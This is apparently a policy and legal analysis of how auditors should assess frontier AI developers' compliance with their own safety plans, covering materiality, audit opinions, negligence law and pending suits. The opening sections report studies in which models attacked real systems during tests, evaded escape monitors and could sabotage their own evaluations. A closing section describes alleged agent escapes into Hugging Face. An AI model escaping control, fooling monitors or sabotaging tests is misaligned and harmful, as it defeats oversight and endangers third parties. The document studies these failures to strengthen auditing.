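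Bad behavior in a test remains good evidence even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model tried to attack real people's systems during a UK government evaluation. In reruns, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result just because the model called the test a simulation.

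A model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects it is being tested, but this method is getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Auditors can learn less from a transcript when a model works out more without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

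The same research shows that a working monitor can miss escapes. In the most weakly protected simulated environment, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the model would escape in ordinary use, because the monitor checked only the model's actions, the developer's safeguards were off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. But if a plan promises only to monitor internal agents, an auditor could confirm from the logs that the monitor ran all year and still not know whether it would catch an escape.

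Auditors should also ask which model helped build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. A misaligned model could sabotage those systems while doing this work. An auditor can use separately written software for the most important tests.

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, since the model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested. An auditor can compare these records with the test results for any model already in use, including one that only the developer's staff use. A model that nobody has used yet has no such records, so the auditor still has to rely mainly on tests for the first decision to put it into use.

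## Weighing deviations and writing the opinion

When testing ends, the auditor knows which commitments the company kept, which it broke and which nobody could check. The auditor then decides whether each deviation is material, considers the deviations together and chooses a form of opinion.

### Materiality without a sum of money

Auditors of financial accounts can set materiality as a sum, such as 5 percent of profit. No such sum exists for a missed bioweapons test, but accountants who report on compliance with laws and contracts are used to working without one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its *AT Section 601*, the auditor considers the nature of the requirement, the nature and frequency of the breaches, and what the report's readers need and expect. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide, as quoted by Unified Compliance, also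 calls for considering qualitative and quantitative factors.

These standards don't list factors for catastrophic risk. The auditor could reasonably ask five questions about each deviation:

- Could it have contributed to catastrophic harm, directly or by weakening a safeguard?
- How long did it last, and how many people or models did it involve?
- Did someone break the commitment knowingly?
- Would another safeguard have prevented the harm anyway?
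- Did the company find and correct it before the auditor did?

Auditors should give the most weight to a deviation's link to catastrophic harm. A late training newsletter is trivial even if a manager delayed it on purpose. Intent still matters, because a manager who knowingly overrode the plan once may do so again. When auditors ask whether other safeguards held, they can easily mistake luck for protection, as when model weights sit unprotected for a month and nobody steals them.

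The auditor should decide before testing which commitments are so important that any breach would be material. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* applies a similar idea to release decisions. A company would name "key areas" in advance, such as how it determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and delay certain releases until it complied in those areas. In financial auditing, PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1* requires the auditor to modify the report if a securities broker is breaking its minimum capital rule at the end of the year, however small the shortfall.

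Deciding early which breaches count as minor makes it harder for a company to argue later that an embarrassing one does. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. That audit would be a good time to settle such disagreements.

### What "substantially complied" means in Illinois

The Illinois act calls for a finding on whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, its rules on plans and disclosure, but doesn't define the phrase. The act lists this finding separately from the description of material deviations, so a company could apparently substantially comply overall and still have a material deviation that the auditor must describe. Levi and colleagues link the two in their summary, saying that the auditor explains deviations if the company has not substantially complied.

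No court has interpreted the phrase in this act, but courts have long used similar ideas elsewhere. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had installed pipe of a different brand from the one named in the contract, but of the same quality. New York's highest court held that the owner still had to pay, but warned that a builder who broke the contract willfully could not expect the same leniency. In *Stasher v. Harger-Haldeman* (1962), a dispute over a car sale, California's Supreme Court defined substantial compliance as actual compliance with the substance essential to "every reasonable objective of the statute".

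Under the California test, the purpose of each requirement matters. A risk report that arrives nine days late can still inform the board. But the main purpose of an evaluation is to reveal danger before anyone is exposed to it, and an evaluation finished after staff have started using the model is too late to do that.

A US tax rule for certain firms that handle payroll for other employers offers a more practical model. NAPEO, the firms' trade association, reproduces the rule in its *Attestation Requirements*. A firm can pass despite immaterial failures to withhold or deposit taxes, but its accountant must summarize the failures and explain why they were immaterial, isolated and not a meaningful lapse. An Illinois auditor could do the same for every deviation it judges minor, so that readers would have enough information to disagree.

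It is unclear whether a company must substantially comply with each requirement or only with Section 10 as a whole. Under the second reading, a company could publish every document on time, ignore an important promise in its plan and still argue that it passed. It is also unclear whether "substantially complied" means the same as the accountants' phrase "complied, in all material respects". The auditor should state in the report which reading of each they used.

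A favorable audit doesn't protect the company from a fine. The penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply" with its plan, without the word "substantially", and ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The Attorney General could therefore pursue a deviation that the auditor considered minor. PCAOB's standard wording for a compliance report states that the examination is not a legal determination.

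### The four opinions

The PCAOB's *AS 3105* sets out the departures from a clean opinion on financial statements, and accountants use the same types of departure when they report on compliance. The table adapts them to a frontier developer's safety plan.

| Opinion | When it fits | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material deviation | The company "complied, in all material respects" |
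| Qualified | A material deviation, or a gap in the evidence, affects a limited part of the plan | "Except for" the matter described, the company complied |
| Adverse | Material deviations affect so much of the plan that the rest gives little comfort | The company "has not complied" |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks so much evidence that serious and widespread deviations could have gone unnoticed | "We do not express an opinion" |

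A company can therefore get an unqualified opinion despite several small deviations. It can also get a qualified opinion after one serious breach, which is a milder result than it would get under the EU's platform audits.

An auditor who can't get enough evidence may also consider withdrawing. Under the PCAOB's compliance standard, the auditor should normally withdraw if the company refuses to state in writing whether it complied. When the law requires the examination, however, the auditor should stay and disclaim an opinion, unless the evidence supports an adverse one. Staying is also better in Illinois, because the act doesn't require a company to announce that its auditor resigned. But a disclaimer may not satisfy the act's requirement for a finding on substantial compliance.

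The AICPA is revising its rules on missing evidence. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, an auditor doing a less intensive review would have to withdraw "when practicable" if missing evidence could hide material and pervasive problems. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, objected that this phrase could cause confusion about when government auditors may withdraw, and preferred a test based on what the law allows. The new rules would apply to work beginning on or after June 15, 2029, too late for the first Illinois audits.

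### Reasonable and limited assurance

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied". For limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found no sign of noncompliance. In reviews of financial statements, accountants usually write that they are "not aware of any material modifications" that the statements need, as Caseware's *Review report required elements matrix* shows. For a safety plan, the wording would be "we are not aware of any material deviation".

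Readers can easily take the negative form as the stronger one because "no material deviation" sounds like a clean record, but its weight depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked. Reviews rely mainly on questioning staff and analyzing figures, although the AICPA has proposed confirming that questions alone are not enough. Brundage and colleagues give a good example of a limited conclusion, in which the auditor states that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used only ordinary access to the model.

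The Illinois act doesn't specify a level of assurance. The AICPA's compliance standard, summarized in O'Reilly's *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*, covers full examinations and agreed-upon procedures, so an accounting firm would normally aim for reasonable assurance. A research organization not bound by that standard might offer less assurance, and should say so in the first paragraph of its report.

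Even an audit that provides reasonable assurance can miss deviations. The PCAOB warns that procedures that catch honest mistakes may not catch deviations that managers and staff conceal together. A serious breach discovered later therefore doesn't by itself prove that the auditor did poor work.

### Deciding the three deviations

The company whose plan contains 40 commitments, 25 of them testable, has now had its audit for 2029. It kept 22 of the 25 and broke three:

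- **A late report.** The safety team owed the board a quarterly report within 30 days and delivered one on day 39.
- **An incomplete access review.** Staff had to check every account with access to model weights. They checked 212 of 240 and missed 28 on a research cluster.
- **Early internal use.** The plan requires a cyberattack evaluation before anyone outside the safety team uses a new model. In March, about 400 engineers used one for 12 days before the evaluation was complete.

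| Question | Late report | Incomplete access review | Early internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to catastrophic harm | Weak; the report contained nothing urgent | Real; a thief could use a forgotten account | Direct; nobody yet knew how well the model could hack |
| Extent | Nine days, one report | Five months, 28 accounts | 12 days, about 400 people |
| Intent | None | None | The head of research knew the rule and approved the use |
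| Other safeguards | Managers had already seen the data | Copying weights also needed two managers' approval, and this control worked | Monitoring ran, but nobody had tested it on this model |
| Found first by | The company | The auditor | The company, which let the use continue |

The late report is not material. The auditor lists it and moves on.

The access review is harder to judge. Three of the 28 accounts belonged to people who had changed jobs and no longer needed access. The auditor decides the deviation is not material, because the two-manager rule would have stopped any of them from copying the weights. If that rule hadn't been working, the deviation would have been material even if nobody had touched the files. The company was "partially compliant" on the three-grade scale in the GovAI paper. The auditor also includes the failure in the assessment of internal controls, because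 the company hadn't noticed it.

The early internal use is material. The evaluation later showed that the model was below the dangerous threshold, but the head of research didn't know that when approving the use. The deviation was deliberate and defeated the purpose of the requirement.

The auditor then considers the three deviations together. They involve different teams and have no common cause, so the two minor ones don't amount to a second material problem. The right opinion is a qualified one. An adverse opinion would fit if the company had skipped the evaluation for most of its new models, because readers could then place little trust in its other testing commitments.

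### Two conclusions from the same facts

An auditor who wanted to please the client could write:

> We independently audited the company's safety commitments for 2029 under the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The company met 22 of the 25 commitments we tested, and none of the three exceptions caused harm. In our opinion, the company substantially complied with its frontier AI framework.

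The figures are correct, and the auditor could defend the last sentence because the law is unsettled. But a reader would probably conclude that the state had set the safety rules and that the company had passed with 88 percent. The 22 commitments are only 55 percent of the plan's 40, and the reader cannot tell that a manager knowingly bypassed a test.

A more honest version is longer:

> We examined whether the company complied in 2029 with 25 commitments in version 4 of its frontier AI framework. The company wrote these commitments itself. In our opinion, the company complied with them in all material respects, except for the following deviation. In March, about 400 employees used a new model for 12 days before the company completed the cyberattack evaluation that the framework requires. A senior manager knew of the requirement and approved the use. We give no opinion on 15 other commitments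 because their wording is too vague to test. These include all four commitments on when to release a model. We did not assess whether following the framework would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and this opinion does not mean that the company's models are safe.

The auditor would list the two minor deviations in an appendix, along with the benchmark used for each commitment that needed judgment. PCAOB illustrates the need for such benchmarks with a rule on capital. A requirement to "maintain $25,000 in capital" already contains the measure, but if a company must "maintain adequate capital", the auditor has to identify the criteria that define "adequate".

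Under the Illinois act, the auditor must also address substantial compliance. It is safest to say specifically that, apart from the evaluation requirement, the company substantially complied with the parts of Section 10 that the auditor could test.

### When the company disagrees

The company might argue that the 400 engineers were taking part in a "pilot", which it doesn't count as use. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may add a paragraph describing the company's interpretation of an unclear requirement, but must also consider whether a requirement open to such readings is still a suitable criterion. The auditor should check how staff used the word before the dispute. If the head of research called the plan an "exception to the evaluation rule" in February, the new interpretation isn't credible.

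The auditor should let the company correct factual errors in a draft but not negotiate the opinion. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes about access, so that a company can't stall until the audit's time runs out.

The PCAOB also expects the company to confirm in writing that it has disclosed all the noncompliance it knows about. If the company refuses, the auditor can't give an unqualified opinion and will ordinarily disclaim an opinion or withdraw. This response is more cautious than the adverse inference Brundage and colleagues favor. A disclaimer is fairer when the company may have a good reason for refusing, but it lets a company with something to hide avoid an adverse opinion.

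### Redactions

The company prepares the public copy of an Illinois report, and readers may suspect that it blacked out the bad news. The auditor can reduce this suspicion by keeping secrets out of the opinion and putting sensitive details in an appendix. The example above reveals no test questions, security settings or model design, so the company would have little reason to redact it.

The act doesn't specify who writes the high-level summary that the company must publish. The GovAI paper suggests that the reviewer write such summaries to limit bias. If the company writes its own and leaves out the early internal use, it risks breaking the act's ban on misleading statements about compliance with its plan.

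### Events after the year ends

Suppose the auditor plans to sign the report on March 20, 2030. The PCAOB distinguishes two kinds of events after the audited year. One kind provides new evidence about that year and may change the opinion, as when logs found in February show that staff used another model too early in November 2029. The auditor has to look for such evidence, for instance by asking about new internal audit reports and regulators' findings.

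A breach of the company's plan in January 2030 falls outside the audited year, so the auditor has no duty to search for it. But an auditor who learns of such a breach should describe it in the report if it is serious and leaving it out would mislead readers.

The opinion also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance that lapses or drops to a lower level when something important changes, such as the model version or its safety settings. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for how large a change should trigger this. Until then, the auditor can at least name the models covered and state that the opinion doesn't extend to later ones.

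### Changes to the plan during the year

If the company replaces version 4 of its plan with version 5 on July 1, the auditor should name both versions in the opinion and report on each separately. A single conclusion for the whole year could hide a breach of a version 4 promise that version 5 dropped.

Suppose version 5 allows staff to use a new model for 30 days before the cyberattack evaluation is due. The March incident still counts as a deviation, because version 4 applied at the time. The auditor should report the change next to the deviation and check that the company published the required justification on time. If engineers again use an untested model for 12 days in 2030, next year's auditor will find no deviation, and readers who don't know the rule changed may think the company has improved.

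## What keeping a plan proves about due care in court

If a frontier model injures someone, the developer's lawyers may cite an auditor's finding that it kept its plan, and the injured person's lawyers may cite any deviation the auditor found. Neither finding decides a negligence claim, because the court must determine whether the developer took reasonable care. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The injured person must also show that the carelessness caused the harm.

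Judge Learned Hand offered a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a safety test would cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of a $100 million loss by 0.5 percentage points. The expected saving is $500,000, so a careful developer would run the test even if its plan didn't require it.

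Courts rarely have figures this good, and nobody has them for catastrophic AI risks. Lawyers therefore use indirect evidence of what reasonable care requires, such as other companies' practices, legal requirements and the company's own instructions to its staff.

### What other developers do

In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, while other tugs nearby had heard the storm warning and taken shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

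The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, takes the same approach. Following industry custom is some evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is some evidence of negligence. In either case, a jury can still reach the opposite conclusion.

It is less clear whether a handful of frontier developers can have a custom. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about a tenant badly cut by a glass shower door, New York's highest court ruled that a custom need not be universal but must be well enough defined that people in the business know about it or ought to. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release probably qualifies, since every major developer says it does this. A custom of halting development at a particular threshold would be much harder to prove.

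A published plan is also only indirect evidence of custom, because it records what a company promised rather than what it did. Audit reports could provide more direct evidence. If several auditors reported that their clients hired outside experts to attack each model's safeguards, a lawyer could use those reports against a developer that never did. But five competing companies may all skip the same expensive precaution, and under *The T.J. Hooper* that shared practice would not excuse them.

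### When obeying the law is enough

Compliance with a statute is also evidence of care, but it usually shows only that the company met a minimum. *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980) closely parallels the case of the developer that runs a weak test. A four-year-old girl in Minnesota was severely burned when her cotton pajamas caught fire at a stove. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but the manufacturer knew the test was poor, and an employee had compared selling the fabric to sitting on a powder keg. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

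Compliance protects a company more when officials have considered the specific danger. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became seriously ill after taking aspirin, and his mother could not read the English warning. California's Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer negligent for not adding a Spanish warning, because legislators and regulators had already dealt in detail with which languages drug labels must use.

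The depth of official review can matter too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state claims over the safety of a heart catheter that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, which averaged 1,200 hours per device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that went through a shorter process averaging 20 hours. The shorter process compared the device with older products and did not establish that it was safe.

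Complying with SB 53 or the Illinois act gives a developer little protection in court. No official approves the plan or decides whether its tests are good enough, so compliance mainly shows that the developer published a document on the required topics and followed it.

Breaking the plan could hurt a developer more than keeping it helps. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if a defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans, so an injured person could argue that a broken promise triggers the presumption. No court has ruled on this, and a judge might hesitate to apply the presumption because legislators never considered the particular promise and the company could have left it out of its plan.

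### A company's own rules

*Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002) is a leading case on companies that break their own rules. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart in Indiana and sued. Her lawyers used the store's manual, which told employees how to deal with spills. The trial judge told jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000, and she was awarded $420,000 after a reduction for her share of the fault.

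Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Jurors could consider the manual, but the judge's instruction was wrong because a company may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires. The legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and a company can't raise or lower it by writing a manual. The court also wanted companies to adopt best practices without turning them into legal duties.

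Some older decisions went further and kept such rules away from the jury. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's Supreme Court reasoned that a company would be better off with no rules if strict ones could be used against it. California, by contrast, lets jurors treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required. Its Supreme Court allowed this in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car.

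The incentive that raised concern in *Fonda* can also push frontier developers toward vague plans. *Wright* reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it. The developer's lawyer can tell jurors that the plan went beyond ordinary care, but they will still hear that the company identified a danger, chose a precaution and then skipped it.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a user's mental health crisis, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for its model GPT-4o into one week. It includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which rests on the rule that someone who takes on a protective task must do it with reasonable care.

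Vague wording lets a developer argue that it kept its plan. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and called the relevant language ambiguous. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, there would be no breach to show a jury.

California's Evidence Code generally bars an injured person from using precautions a company took after an accident to prove that the company was negligent beforehand. A developer therefore needn't wait until a lawsuit is over to fix a bad plan.

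### One injury under two plans

Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's network and switch off its patient monitors. A patient dies, and the family sues the developer. Most of the developer's competitors run at least eight hacking tests before a release, including one on hospital networks.

As before, Developer A ran nine of its ten promised tests, and Developer B promised only "appropriate testing" and ran four. A skipped its test on hospital networks, and none of B's four tests covered hospitals either.

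| Evidence | Developer A: strict plan, broken | Developer B: weak plan, kept |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Helps A on the number of tests, but hurts it on the missing hospital test | Hurts B on both |
| Compliance with the law | A broke its statutory duty to follow its plan | B complied, but the law sets no minimum for testing |
| The company's own rules | A recognized the danger and skipped the precaution | The family can't point to a specific broken promise |

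Both developers could lose. A's trial might be more embarrassing, because the family's lawyer could show jurors the exact sentence that the company ignored. But B has a weaker case that it was careful. An expert witness could testify that four tests were too few and use A's plan to show that a hospital test was practical.

The presumption of negligence probably wouldn't apply to A in this case. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a judge could find that one patient's death was not the kind of harm it was written to prevent.

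The family would also have to show that skipping the test contributed to the patient's death. If A's managers would have released the model without stronger safeguards whatever the score, A could argue that skipping the test changed nothing, though the family would answer that ignoring a bad score is careless too. If the skipped test had been about power grids, skipping it would have almost no bearing on the death.

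### What happened to the legal protection in SB 813

A certificate from an outside body could add to this evidence, or a legislature could give it a special legal effect. California considered giving certificates such an effect in SB 813, which dealt with independent verification organizations, but backed away from the idea in stages.

Under the March 2025 version, a company could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified by a state-approved private body at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it would also cover businesses that used the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them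 kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful until someone introduced evidence that it had not. The protection no longer extended to businesses that only used the model.

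This second version was much weaker than it sounds. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption that contrary evidence can overturn adds little once that person has an expert witness. It might still have helped developers by discouraging weak claims or lowering settlements. The bill stalled in committee that May, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*.

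By June 2026, the provisions listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included no presumption, but under them a company would not be liable solely for failing to meet one of the new standards. The law signed in September kept that rule. Under the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

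The clause no longer gives developers immunity or a presumption in their favor. It does give them a statutory argument for letting jurors hear about an audit, but many judges would have allowed that anyway. An audit against a developer's own plan would qualify only if it also used a standard identified through the law, and the state has yet to identify any. Read literally, the clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but doesn't mention the result. If the result was bad, an injured person's lawyer will want jurors to hear about it.

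### Ohio's safe harbor for data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a complete defense against negligence suits over personal data stolen by hackers if it had a written security program and complied with it. The program must also reasonably conform to one of the outside frameworks named in the act, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 family or the Center for Internet Security's controls, so a company can't qualify for the defense by following a standard it invented. Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS together with another listed framework.

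The company has to prove all this in court, but it doesn't need a certificate. When a framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to comply with the new version, so legislators don't have to amend the act each time. The act scales the required program to the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so the parties can still argue over whether a small clinic did enough.

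Connecticut offered a smaller reward in 2021. A company with a similar program can avoid punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, but it still has to pay for the harm. That seems a better model for a field with immature standards, because victims can still be compensated if the standard is wrong.

Neither law could be adapted to frontier AI by changing a few words. The cybersecurity frameworks they list contain controls that companies have used against real attackers for years. An AI version would have to name something like the EU Code of Practice, which lets developers choose many of their own limits on risk.

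### Whether keeping a self-written plan should protect a developer

The best argument for legal protection is that it would let developers make ambitious plans without being penalized for them. Developer A could promise ten tests without worrying that a lawyer would use the tenth against it in court. A predictable legal rule might also encourage developers to invest in precautions before an accident. Academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 argued that legal clarity would help the technology spread.

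But protecting any developer that keeps its plan would reward Developer B most. B could earn immunity by running four tests, and the patient's family would go uncompensated because of a standard they had no part in choosing. Requiring an auditor to confirm that B kept its plan wouldn't help, since B did keep it.

Opponents of SB 813 had similar worries even about certificates based on an outside body's rules. The Judiciary Committee expected certified companies to do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers, since a company that found one might no longer be able to claim that it never meant any harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that immunity was unnecessary. They said a developer could already use its compliance with good standards to argue that it had been careful, and that victims should be able to show when the standards were bad.

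That argument is persuasive, and it is compatible with a narrower rule that protects strict plans. A legislature could tell courts that breaking a promise is not in itself negligence if the promise exceeded an external minimum. Developer A would then have less reason to cut its ten promised tests to eight, while Developer B would still have to defend promising four. Again, though, somebody would first have to write the minimum.

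### False statements about a plan

A developer can also be liable for what it tells the public about its safety work, even if nobody was hurt. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General only has to show that a business statement was likely to deceive people. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim under this law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. A developer's statements about its laboratories could lead to similar claims.

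Penalties can grow quickly when a court counts each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Other states have similar laws. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 on grounds including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

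Specific statements carry more legal risk than vague ones. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive violated the company's ethics code, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that publishing the code had not misled investors, because the code was aspirational. A developer that writes "we care deeply about safety" has a similar defense, but one that writes "we monitor every research agent at all times" has made a claim that others can check against its logs.

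A company can keep its safety plan and still mislead people about it, for example by running the multiple-choice quiz it promised but advertising it as "rigorous biological testing". A company that misses one of ten promised tests didn't necessarily lie when it made the promise. It would be in a worse position if its managers had already decided to stop running the tenth test but left the promise on the website.

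A clean audit can become part of a misleading statement. If the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own plan, and the company announces that "independent auditors have confirmed our models are safe", the announcement is false even though the audit report is accurate.

### When an auditor is liable

The developer can sue an auditor who did careless work, because the two have a contract. The public's ability to sue depends largely on whether the harm was physical or financial.

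For physical harm, many US courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who provides a service to another party and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third persons. If that provider is careless, it can be liable to an injured third person when one of these is true:

- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third person;
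- the client or the third person was harmed by relying on its work.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. A federal judge relied on section 324A to let the claim go ahead. An AI auditor could face a similar claim if it carelessly reported that a developer's filters stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and the developer released the model because of that report.

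An auditor's duty extends only as far as the work it took on. An auditor hired to check whether a company ran its test has a good defense to the claim that it should have demanded a better one. This gives auditors a reason to state their scope precisely, which helps readers. It also gives them a reason to refuse to judge whether the test was adequate, because doing so would expose them to much larger claims.

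Investors who lose money have a harder time in court. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors sued the accounting firm Arthur Young over its clean opinion on Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts. The accounts showed a small profit, but according to the investors' evidence, the company had lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983.

California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. The judges worried that one careless audit could bring claims out of proportion to the auditor's fault, and noted that the client controls most of the information. Auditors can still be liable to the specific people their report was meant to influence for negligent misrepresentation, and to a wider group for fraud. Someone who bought shares in a frontier developer after reading a public summary of its safety audit would therefore struggle to win a negligence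 claim against the auditor.

### The auditor that missed fake breast implants

The French Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal shows how difficult such cases can be even when people are physically harmed. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under EU law. TÜV's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always giving notice, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

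Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had compared PIP's invoices and delivery notes with its production. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

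In France, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021 in a case brought by other women. TÜV maintained that it had also been a victim of PIP's fraud. Even after more than a decade of litigation, the same certifier could win in one country and lose in another.

A frontier AI auditor can reduce this risk with the kind of check Schmitt described, such as comparing a developer's cloud bills with its disclosed training runs. An auditor who sees a large unexplained gap and doesn't ask about it will have trouble blaming the company's dishonesty later. The threat of liability can encourage such checks only up to a point, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any auditing firm owns or can insure.

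### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI will test what a court considers adequate safeguards when no technical standard exists. The suit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares.

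The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, only when Hugging Face reported it. The company has told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the state says it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

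These are allegations, and OpenAI contests the suit. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also cites its published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behavior.

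The spokesperson's first point is close to a defense based on custom. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that the whole industry fell short, and several nonprofits are already accusing other developers as well. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies alongside OpenAI, and describes unauthorized access by AI agents to outside systems.

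The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure, monitored environments. A good conformity audit could have provided evidence on both points by comparing the policies with the logs, and the public statements with what staff were doing.

Adequacy is the harder part of the case. According to the summary by Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, the complaint treats it as unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the level of risk. The judge has no document that specifies which safeguards match which risk. OpenAI could lose on this claim even if it followed every internal policy, and it could win even if it broke several. The outside inquiry into the attack can't settle whether the safeguards were adequate, because it didn't cover how effective they were.

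Courts have dealt with a similar lack of standards in cybersecurity. After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, the company argued that the Federal Trade Commission had never told it what security it needed. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC's case proceed, reasoning that the general ban on unfair practices gave Wyndham enough notice that it had to weigh the likely harm against the cost of better protection. That decision doesn't bind a California judge, but it suggests that the lack of a standard won't by itself defeat the state's claim.

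A court may find it harder to write a remedy than to find a violation. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a "reasonable" security program, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. A California judge who ordered OpenAI only to use adequate safeguards could face the same objection.

The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, although misleading statements could raise the count considerably. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works.

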